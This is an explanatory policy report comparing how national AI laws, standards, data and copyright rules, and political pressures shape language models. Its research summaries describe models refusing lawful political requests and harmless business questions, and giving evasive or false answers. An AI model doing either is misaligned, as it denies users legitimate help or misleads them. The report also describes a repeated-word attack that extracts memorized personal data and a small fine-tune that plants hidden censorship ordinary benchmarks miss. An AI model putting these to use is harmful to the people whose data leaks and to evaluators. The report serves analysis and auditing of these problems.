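Because thresholds differ, most of these rules do not apply to some models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations has systemic-risk duties in the EU but is below the 10²⁶ threshold in New York and South Korea. Most national models are trained with even fewer calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text, so a model the size of Singapore's, with 27 billion weights, would need over 600 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, many times more than developers are known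 to use.

China's political content rules are the hardest to fit into a shared product, though they don't strictly conflict with other countries' laws. No EU law requires a chatbot to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so a version that avoids the subject would be legal in Paris. But few people there would want it, and the company would probably build a separate version for China. A July 2025 US executive order comes closer to a conflict, though it covers only government purchases. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it is hard to imagine the same answers satisfying both those agencies and China's regulators.

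A Chinese developer selling in Europe might be unable to comply with both EU and Chinese law. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model, while China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without permission. It is unclear whether this ban covers AI Act inquiries, and Chinese officials could grant permission.

So these laws allow most of the system to be shared. All four versions of the chatbot can use the same model, with different labels, filters and paperwork. The main exception is China, where the company would also need a local business and a successful filing.

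### How standards turn duties into tests

Laws tend to describe goals, such as "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", while technical standards describe what a company has to do and what an auditor can check. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and find that companies are often unsure which to follow.

China's standard for generative AI is the most concrete of the main standards. It began as a technical document from a national standards committee in 2024 and later became a national standard. It lists 31 kinds of risk, many of them about content. A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of at least 500 questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 percent of another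 set that it should. These thresholds turn a vague duty to uphold certain values into something engineers can measure, though people still have to judge the answers.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses its risks, keeps records and corrects problems. A company that passes gets a certificate, but the standard sets no score that a model must reach, so two certified companies could release models with very different safeguards.

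European standards bodies are writing standards specifically for the AI Act. Once the EU has officially published a standard, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", so regulators start by assuming the company has met the duties the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide this legal advantage. The European drafts also focus more on harm to people's health, safety and rights, whereas the ISO standard lets a company organize its work around its own objectives. But many of the European standards are unfinished, which is one reason the EU delayed its high-risk rules. In the meantime, developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice or persuade the Commission that some other method is adequate.

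The risk management framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, is the loosest of the four. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), is voluntary and offers no certificate. States can still give such documents some legal weight. California, for example, requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards in their safety frameworks.

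None of the four limits, for example, how much help a model may give someone building a biological weapon. Frontier developers mostly set such limits themselves.

### Crosswalks, mutual recognition and machine-readable reports

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another. NIST hosts one between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and in 2023 it worked with Singapore's IMDA on another for AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. If a company has assessed a chatbot's effects on people for its ISO certificate, the crosswalk shows which parts of the NIST framework's "map" function that assessment covers. The company can then save staff time by reusing the documents and filling in what is missing. However, no regulator has to accept the result.

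Under mutual recognition, governments go further and agree to accept each other's tests or certificates. Each side usually keeps its own rules. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, for example, an American laboratory could test telecommunications equipment against European requirements, and European authorities would accept its certificate. The AI Act similarly lets testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU qualify to assess high-risk AI systems.

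Governments so far issue few approvals of frontier models that other governments could recognize. The EU and the American states rely mainly on what developers test and report themselves, and neither certifies that a model is safe. China issues filing numbers, but they partly certify that a model follows Chinese political rules, a certification other governments have no reason to accept.

Sharing information would be easier. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that American states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. States could then learn from one another's reports even if each kept its own rules.

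*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the reports themselves easier to reuse by giving each AI system a "risk manifest", a file that software can read. The manifest would identify the system and its developer and describe the system's purpose, data, performance and known limitations. An example manifest, for a tool that helps sort hospital patients by urgency, includes two fairness scores, the carbon emissions from training, a warning that nobody has validated the tool for children, and its "high-risk" classification under the AI Act. A regulator in another country could read the same file and apply its own limits.

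Wasi and colleagues borrow the idea partly from software bills of materials, which list a program's components. These lists spread largely because the US government began asking its suppliers for them, and the researchers hope public buyers could do the same for AI.

They also acknowledge a serious weakness. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a score since the developer signed the file, but not that the developer ran a fair test. They propose letting independent auditors repeat the test on the same data, which requires governments to agree on whom to trust. The proposal's three main measures are bias, energy use and the origin of data. It also has fields for security and misuse, but New York's law and the EU's systemic-risk rules would need much more detail on those.

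Better tables and files cannot settle disagreements about what the law should allow. If one government bans an answer that another permits, a crosswalk can only record the difference. The same is true when governments disagree about how much risk is acceptable or whose laboratories to trust.

### Do companies follow EU rules everywhere?

A company could avoid much of the repetition by following the strictest large market's rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after the spread of EU rules on chemicals, privacy and other subjects to other countries. She argued that it happens when a market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions costs more than following the strict rule everywhere.

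On this reasoning, some parts of the AI Act should affect products outside Europe more than others. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so the company in the example would test and document one model for everyone. Labels can vary by location, because software can show the EU's icon to users in Lyon and leave it out in Chicago. A company can also delay a product's release in Europe.

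The evidence on testing is mixed, and it is difficult to say how much the EU's AI Act has added. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. But the code builds on safety frameworks that several developers had published before the act became law in 2024, so American companies and the EU influenced each other.

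Governments have not simply copied the EU's AI Act. China had rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI before the act passed. New York and South Korea use a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, which matches the one the Biden administration used in 2023 and is ten times higher than the EU's. A proposed Korean amendment would bring South Korea's rules somewhat closer to the EU's. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) says the amendment would require developers to add machine-readable marks and the services that use their models to add visible labels. The EU divides these duties similarly.

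The Brussels effect probably makes some AI testing and documentation more uniform, but it seems to do little about content rules or local registration.

### What compliance and decoupling might cost

The best-known estimates of compliance cost come from work for the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The Commission expected the supplier of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

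The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, used the study to estimate a €31 billion cost to the European economy over five years. The researchers behind the study objected that their figure of 17 percent in added costs applied only to high-risk systems from companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The total therefore depends heavily on how many systems count as high-risk and how much of the required work companies would do anyway.

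None of these estimates fits the chatbot in the example, because the 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would probably still enter a large market even if compliance cost several million, but a small company might not. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that Korean startups worried about the burden and found the law's language vague. Wasi and colleagues accept that standards can favor large companies, but argue that several incompatible sets of rules are even harder on small ones.

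Decoupling, in which countries cut technology ties, would cost far more. In the 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues estimated losses of around 5 percent of GDP for many countries. They assumed that new barriers would split high-tech trade among a few large hubs, that workers and capital would end up in less productive industries, and that knowledge would spread more slowly across borders. In 2022, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers, economists working with the World Trade Organization, modeled a broader break between a US-led and a China-led bloc. They found losses of up to 12 percent in some regions. Poorer regions lost the most because they benefit from technology that arrives through trade.

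Both estimates cover much more than AI and describe a deeper split than today's, since model weights and open-source code still cross borders. They also predate the boom in generative AI, so they may undervalue the knowledge at stake. Neither measures the much smaller cost of filing the same safety report with four governments.

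## How do national data rules divide AI?

Most of the laws in the previous section apply to finished products, but data rules can restrict a developer as soon as it starts collecting training material. While people use the model, the rules can also restrict the developer from moving users' data to another country and keeping records of conversations.

### Collecting training material

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it appears on a public web page. A developer that copies much of the web therefore collects personal data and needs a legal ground for doing so. Developers often rely on "legitimate interest", which means weighing their own interests against those of the people in the data.

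Lawyers disagree about how far this legal ground extends. In April 2026, EU governments opposed settling the question by writing the ground into the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On October 21 they agreed to write it in, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Under their text, health records and other sensitive data may end up in training material only incidentally. A developer that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep the model from revealing it. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament probably won't settle its own position until February 2027.

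Chinese law gives developers more freedom to use personal information that is already public, within reasonable limits. But China's standard for generative AI restricts content by requiring developers to sample each source before collecting from it and skip the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state privacy laws mostly exempt public information. Copyright is usually the bigger legal risk for developers there.

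### Three approaches to copyright

Since 2019, EU law has let anyone copy works for "text and data mining" if they can lawfully access them and the owner hasn't opted out in a form that software can read. It is still uncertain whether this covers training a language model. A Hungarian publisher's suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, according to its *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

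The court's adviser in the case published a non-binding opinion on November 3. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) recommends that the court decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still discusses those questions, and he considers training to involve copying. But he finds that it neither conflicts with the normal use of a work nor unreasonably harms the work's owner, which suggests that the exception covers training.

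Japan is more permissive. Since 2019, its copyright law has let companies and others copy works for data analysis, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the work itself. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The main limit is that the copying must not unreasonably harm them, as it might if a developer copied a database that they sell for analysis.

American courts decide case by case whether copying is "fair use". In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers on training, but for different reasons. William Alsup found that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not build a library of pirated ones, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but suggested that plaintiffs with better evidence of harm to the market for books could win a similar case.

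Suppose a developer trains a model in Tokyo on newspaper articles whose publisher has opted out under EU law. The training is probably legal in Japan. If the developer then offers the model in Europe, the AI Act requires it to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and the act's preamble says this applies wherever the training took place. The preamble isn't binding, so it is unclear how much the publisher could do. The developer could avoid the problem by training one model without those articles and offering it everywhere, which is cheaper than training a second model.

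### Moving users' data abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of any amount of personal data to countries outside the EU and its close partners. A company can send data freely to places whose protection the European Commission has approved, such as Japan. To send data elsewhere, it usually signs standard contract terms and checks whether local law would undermine them. Remote access also counts as a transfer. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view Europeans' data without adequate safeguards. Worries about data reaching China also prompted some European action against DeepSeek.

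In China, the procedure for exporting data depends mainly on how many people the data covers. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that companies can export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people without an official procedure. For data on 100,000 to 1 million people a year, a company can sign a standard contract or, since January 2026, get a certificate. Above 1 million, it needs a government security assessment, as Morgan Lewis' *China's Data Outbound Rules Update* (2025) explains. For sensitive data, such as health records, the assessment is required from 10,000 people. "Important data", which could affect national security or the economy, requires an assessment in any amount.

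Since April 2025, the American rule has restricted access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Russia and four other countries, and by companies and people tied to them. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025) sets thresholds of 10,000 people for health data and 100 for human genomes. Selling or licensing the data to these recipients is illegal. Hiring them to store it is legal with security measures, except for genomes and similar biological data. The rule has a large gap for chatbots because its definition of a sale leaves out companies that collect data directly from the people concerned. An American who types symptoms into a Chinese chatbot therefore probably falls outside the ban on sales.

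A company can comply with many national data rules by storing Europeans' conversations in Europe and Chinese users' conversations in China, while running the same model in both places. Separating the data this way makes it harder to train the next version of the model on everyone's conversations.

### Keeping records of conversations

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs it, and people can often have their data deleted. But once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, companies will have to keep those systems' logs for at least six months. China also requires network operators to keep certain logs for six months, but its 2023 measures on generative AI forbid services from illegally keeping inputs that identify a user. Under a Chinese standard, users must also be able to reach, within four clicks, the setting that stops training on their conversations.

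The clearest conflict between national rules came in May 2025, when a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The conversations were possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI objected that the order went against its privacy commitments. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but for a few months the American order could have required OpenAI to keep conversations that European users were entitled to have erased.

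### Why models cross borders more easily than their data

A company can often export what a model learned from data that must stay in the country. The model's weights mostly record patterns across millions of documents, such as which words tend to follow which, and the developer can send the weights without the documents. A model the size of Singapore's fits on one chip, no matter how many documents its developer trained it on.

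Companies can also work out protected data when no model is transferred. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes a navigation app in Taiwan that showed accurate countdowns for red lights. The official timings were stored on protected government networks, but the company had inferred them from where drivers stopped.

Models memorize some of their training material word for word. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, it began to produce passages of training text instead, some with people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages for about $200.

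European regulators have disagreed about what this means for the weights. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argues that language models store no personal data. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "Mü" and "ller" and learns how often one follows the other, which by itself reveals nothing about her. The commissioner accepts that attackers sometimes recover training data, but thinks this takes so much skill, money and access to the original data that it shouldn't count in law.

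Five months later, *Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (2024), from the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, came to a different conclusion: personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. If someone could extract that data by means they are reasonably likely to use, the model isn't anonymous, and regulators have to judge this case by case. *Language models with and without personal data*, from the Swiss law firm VISCHER, treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is likely to use that prompt in a given application.

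The board has the better argument, because Nasr and colleagues' attack was cheap and a long passage that matches the training data exactly is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the board's approach leaves developers unsure of their legal position when they release a model. If the weights contain personal data, sending them to a server in China could count as a transfer under the GDPR. A person might also demand that the developer remove their details, which is hard to do without damaging the rest of the model, and harder once thousands of people have downloaded it.

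American rules have ended up fairly close to the board's view. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) raised the prospect of a transatlantic split after Hamburg's paper. A month later, California amended its privacy law to say that an AI system capable of revealing personal information can contain it. The federal rule on sensitive data doesn't cover inferences on their own, but it covers some models. In one example from the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the American subsidiary of a company based in one of the six countries the rule covers develops a chatbot trained on Americans' health records. The chatbot can reproduce those records, and the subsidiary may not license it to its parent.

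Courts have also disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain copies of copyrighted works. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier, a London judge had found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on.

### One hospital model, trained two ways

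Suppose hospitals in Munich, Boston and Shanghai want to train a model that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays. The Munich hospital has records on 20,000 patients, the Boston hospital 50,000 and the Shanghai hospital 30,000.

The simplest method is to pool the records in Boston. The Munich hospital needs a legal ground for using health data. It also needs a contract with standard terms, unless the Boston hospital belongs to the EU's approved transfer scheme with the United States. The Shanghai hospital needs a government security assessment because it has more than 10,000 patients' sensitive records. Both could avoid these steps if the records were truly anonymous, but anonymizing them is difficult when each X-ray comes with a medical history.

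American law allows Boston to receive all this. However, the pool would include health data on 50,000 Americans, so Boston could not sell the Shanghai hospital access to it. The US rule covers even anonymized data. An exemption for federally funded research might help. Otherwise, the Shanghai doctors might contribute 30,000 records to a pool they couldn't access.

With federated learning, the records stay where they are:

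1. A server sends each hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains it for a short time on its own patients.
3. The hospitals send back the changes in the weights, but no X-rays.
4. The server averages the changes, counting each hospital in proportion to its patients, and sends out the new model. The cycle then repeats, often hundreds of times.

If training in Munich raises one weight by 0.03, training in Boston raises it by 0.01 and training in Shanghai lowers it by 0.01, the server changes it by

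(20,000 × 0.03 + 50,000 × 0.01 − 30,000 × 0.01) / 100,000 = 0.008

Federated training can lose little accuracy. In 2020 Micah Sheller and colleagues trained a model to outline brain tumors using data from ten institutions, and the federated version reached 99 percent of the quality of the pooled one. But results get worse when the sites' data differ a lot. In a 2018 experiment by Yue Zhao and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 55 percentage points when each participant had examples of only one category, a far more extreme difference than three hospitals would have from different scanners and patients. Giving every participant a small shared dataset, equal to 5 percent of the total, recovered about 30 points on one test. For the three hospitals, 5 percent would be 5,000 patients, below both the American and the Chinese thresholds of 10,000, although Shanghai would still need a contract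 or certificate for its share.

Federated learning takes more work in other ways. Every hospital needs its own chips and engineers, and all three must label pneumonia the same way, because nobody can check the whole collection for mistakes. Sending the model back and forth takes little bandwidth if the model is small. A model with 25 million weights at four bytes each would generate about 120 gigabytes of traffic over 200 rounds among three hospitals. A model the size of Singapore's would generate about 65 terabytes, so the method suits a hospital better than a frontier developer.

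Federated learning also does not remove all the legal risk. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training images from the model updates alone. The hospitals can encrypt their updates so that the server can read only the sum, or add random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. They would still have to check whether the finished model could reveal patients' records.

### What researchers have measured

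The best measurements concern websites that refuse to let developers copy their content. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that, within a year, new restrictions had closed off about 5 percent of all the text in C4, a widely used training set, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. No law required website owners to impose these restrictions, but EU copyright law can give them legal force.

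Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025) then tested whether obeying such restrictions makes a model worse. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the restricted pages. General knowledge hardly suffered, but performance in biomedicine fell when the training data excluded major publishers. The results might differ for much larger models, because their developers are closer to running out of good text.

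The evidence on privacy law is less direct. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) compared European companies with similar American ones and estimated that the GDPR led the European companies to store 26 percent less data and do 15 percent less computing. Their study covers business data in general and doesn't show that any AI model got worse. According to a study described by Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, data protection is the main regulatory cause of delayed releases in Europe, though a delayed model isn't necessarily weaker.

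Much of the rest is assertion. In the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies told EU governments that an unclear legal basis for training was holding back European AI. They may be right about the uncertainty, but they have an interest in looser rules. Zable and Verhulst list fragmented data governance among seven trends, based on discussions with 19 practitioners, and say they did not measure it. There seem to be no published estimates of how China's export assessments or the American rule on sensitive data affect model quality.

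## Do models from different countries behave differently?

A developer's country can affect how a model answers, through the text the developer uses, the answers it rewards during training, the content laws it follows and the filters it adds to its service. All four affect how a Chinese chatbot answers questions about June 1989, when the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing.

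### One question, four influences

A model first learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. After decades of censorship, Chinese websites contain little about 1989 and a great deal that the state wrote or approved. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, and found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with articles the authorities had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64 percent of the total, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3 to 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this text by excluding those sites.

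Waight and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted news to see how such text affects a model's answers. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After 64,000 articles, its description of China had changed from an autocracy to a democratic country.

Developers then train the model on example answers and reward the kinds they prefer. If the examples about 1989 are refusals, the model learns to refuse, even from a few examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, but its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change.

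This later training also seems to matter in commercial models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after this training. Among the topics tested, the difference was largest on politically sensitive questions about China. In Llama 2, the difference was smaller on these questions than on harmless ones. The comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended this.

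China's content rules work through the other three influences. Companies have to screen training data and answers, and retrain models that produce illegal content. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe a 2025 government campaign during which the developer Baichuan tightened its standards for collecting web pages and other companies improved their software for detecting political content. A developer that fears a fine for one forbidden answer has good reason to block many harmless answers as well.

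Finally, the company can add filters outside the model to check each question and answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or replace answers about Tiananmen and Taiwan. These filters run on DeepSeek's servers and are not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model doesn't get them.

### Why a downloaded model may answer differently

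A model's answers can depend on how the user reaches it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own API but answered all 20 when the same requests reached Moonshot's servers through another company. Six of the refused questions were about the video game maker Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

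Filters like these block very little ordinary text. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), the services of Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), blocked only three of 1,024 randomly chosen Wikipedia introductions. The three were about Taiwanese warships, a Chinese intellectual purged in the 1950s and the Hong Kong activist Simon Cheng. The Cheng text also mentions a prostitution charge, which he denies, so politics may not have triggered the filter in that case.

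Downloading a model doesn't necessarily remove its censorship. Naseh and colleagues found that R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, censored answers even when it ran outside DeepSeek's service. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when asked to "Discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square", it skipped the reasoning and replied that it couldn't answer. Such refusals were rare, and in 97 percent of the censored cases R1 gave a stock answer that praised China or repeated the official position.

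*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek's R1 gave noticeably different answers from a group of mostly Western models on 100 sensitive questions about China, but a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not. This is hard to reconcile with what Naseh and colleagues found. Hosts can add instructions or change settings, and the two papers scored answers differently, either of which might explain the conflict. A company that plans to use R1 would have to test the copy it will run.

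### When models refuse

Refusals are the easiest difference to measure. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in up to 100 separate conversations. They identified refusals by looking for short answers with phrases such as "I cannot". When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just less capable or more cautious in general.

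*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more precise experiment that changed only the place in each request. The requests were for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in an invented place. In one example, Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

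The Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people organize, even in support of the government. They refused 54 percent of requests to organize pro-government activity but only 24 percent of requests to express pro-government opinions. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated some criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that merely criticized a government. Three of the four models could usually tell that such requests didn't involve organizing, and labeled 95 percent of them correctly when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them.

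American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that Chinese developers' models aren't the only ones that treat China as a special case, but it doesn't establish why American models do.

Refusals can also affect business users who have no interest in politics. In the test on company reports, three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. Its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and the mention of a Chinese leader alone appears to have triggered the refusals.

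### When models leave things out or get them wrong

Omissions are harder to detect than refusals because the user still gets an answer. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Another model checked what each description included. The researchers counted an accusation or achievement missing from one model's description as an omission if at least 80 percent of the models mentioned it.

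Baidu's model rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them, though the evidence for these omissions is thin. The models agreed on at least one crime for only 9 of the 57 people born in China. Most of the models were Western, so a Chinese model's answer could look like an omission when it merely differed from theirs. Answer length also matters, since the models with the most omissions (Baidu's, Russia's YandexGPT and Anthropic's Claude) all tended to write short answers.

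Noels and colleagues' results on refusals are easier to interpret. Models from several countries seem to refuse most often when the politics are close to home. The Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

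Pan and Xu's evidence is weaker for false answers than for refusals. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the main facts. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they scored. But Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were no worse than the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. An answer like this may result from censorship, but models also invent facts when their training data contains little about a person.

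Some models avoid a subject without refusing or stating anything false. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models gave evasive replies to 23 percent of political requests, compared with 2 percent in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) gives examples from models that describe pictures. When asked a neutral question about an image related to Tiananmen or Xinjiang, a Chinese model might use a euphemism or praise the official position, while a comparison model would describe the image. If developers are moving from refusals to answers like these, counting refusals will increasingly understate the difference between Chinese models and others.

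### When models judge people differently

Models can also agree on the facts about a person and still portray that person differently. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 prominent people, then had each model rate how favorable its own descriptions were, from "very negative" to "very positive". They avoided asking for opinions directly because small changes in wording can alter models' answers to political questionnaires. But since each model graded its own text, some of the differences may come from the grading.

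Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favorably than American models answering in English did, and rated many Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders more favorably. The biggest contrast between regions involved Arabic models. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, gave relatively low ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Germany's Teuken, which its developers designed to reflect European values, was near the opposite extreme when it answered in French or Spanish.

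Models from the same country also differed widely. In the United States, Gemini favored people associated with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favored people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. In China, Baidu's model was more supportive of China and Russia than Alibaba's, perhaps because Alibaba wants international customers.

Many governments want models that reflect local values. Singh and Sengupta count local languages, values and cultural priorities as one of the four parts of their measure of AI sovereignty. But tests of models for India and Southeast Asia have tended to measure knowledge more than values, and the early results were poor. Sshubam Verma and colleagues (2024) gave more than 40 models exam questions in 11 Indian languages. GPT-4o did best, while models adapted to particular Indian languages scored only slightly better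 than chance. Jann Railey Montalan and colleagues (2024) wrote 150 questions about everyday life in the Philippines. The best model got 46 percent right, and Filipinos got 89 percent. Abdelrahman Sadallah and colleagues (2025) found that open models with up to 32 billion parameters also struggled with questions about daily life in 13 Arab countries.

These tests predate the newest national models, which may do better, but they show that training a model on a local language doesn't guarantee that it understands local life.

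### How much depends on the test?

The main studies of political behavior chose their questions in very different ways:

| Study | Models | Languages | Questions or requests | How researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | 19 | 6 | 3,991 people | Prominence on Wikipedia |
| Noels and colleagues | 14 | 6 | 2,371 people | Politically active people from the same list |
| Pan and Xu | 9 | 2 | 145 | Mostly subjects that China censors |
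| Liu and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 216 in the place experiment | Matched sets with one feature changed |
| Naseh and colleagues | R1 and 7 related models | 4 | 10,030 | Questions that R1 had censored |

A high rate of censorship means little unless we know how the questions were chosen. R1 censored all 10,030 English questions in Naseh and colleagues' set because they had kept only the questions it censored. They later wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The second test is a better measure of how R1 treats those topics, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would notice the censorship.

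Questions about China are also bound to make Chinese models look unusual. When *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* instead used 100 questions on sensitive topics in US politics, R1's answers did not differ significantly from those of the mostly Western models it was compared with.

The choice of models can matter just as much. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models' extra refusals were specific to politics, using harmful requests such as ones about manipulating elections. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The experiment that changed only the place is more convincing because it compares each model with itself.

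The same model can answer a question differently depending on the language of the prompt. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in both Chinese and English. Research assistants then compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favorable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance.

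Waight and colleagues found a related pattern when they tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favor its government in the local language compared with English. The team has since found the same pattern in newer models.

In Pan and Xu's test, a model's origin seems to affect refusals more than language does. Liu and colleagues' results are more complicated, because the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad was 62 percentage points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. The gap was smaller in Chinese partly because the models evaded requests more often in that language, and it widens when the researchers count evasions as failures to help.

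Model versions also differ, even within the same company. DeepSeek's general-purpose V3 censored only 13 percent of the questions that Naseh and colleagues collected from R1. The ChatGLM version in Pan and Xu's test came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in 2023, which may help explain its low refusal rate.

The differences persist in some recent models. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on various claims. The share of requests that DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 fulfilled was 55 to 78 percentage points lower for accurate claims critical of China than for harmless political claims. Z.ai's GLM 5.2, also from a Chinese developer, showed no such drop.

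### What models have in common

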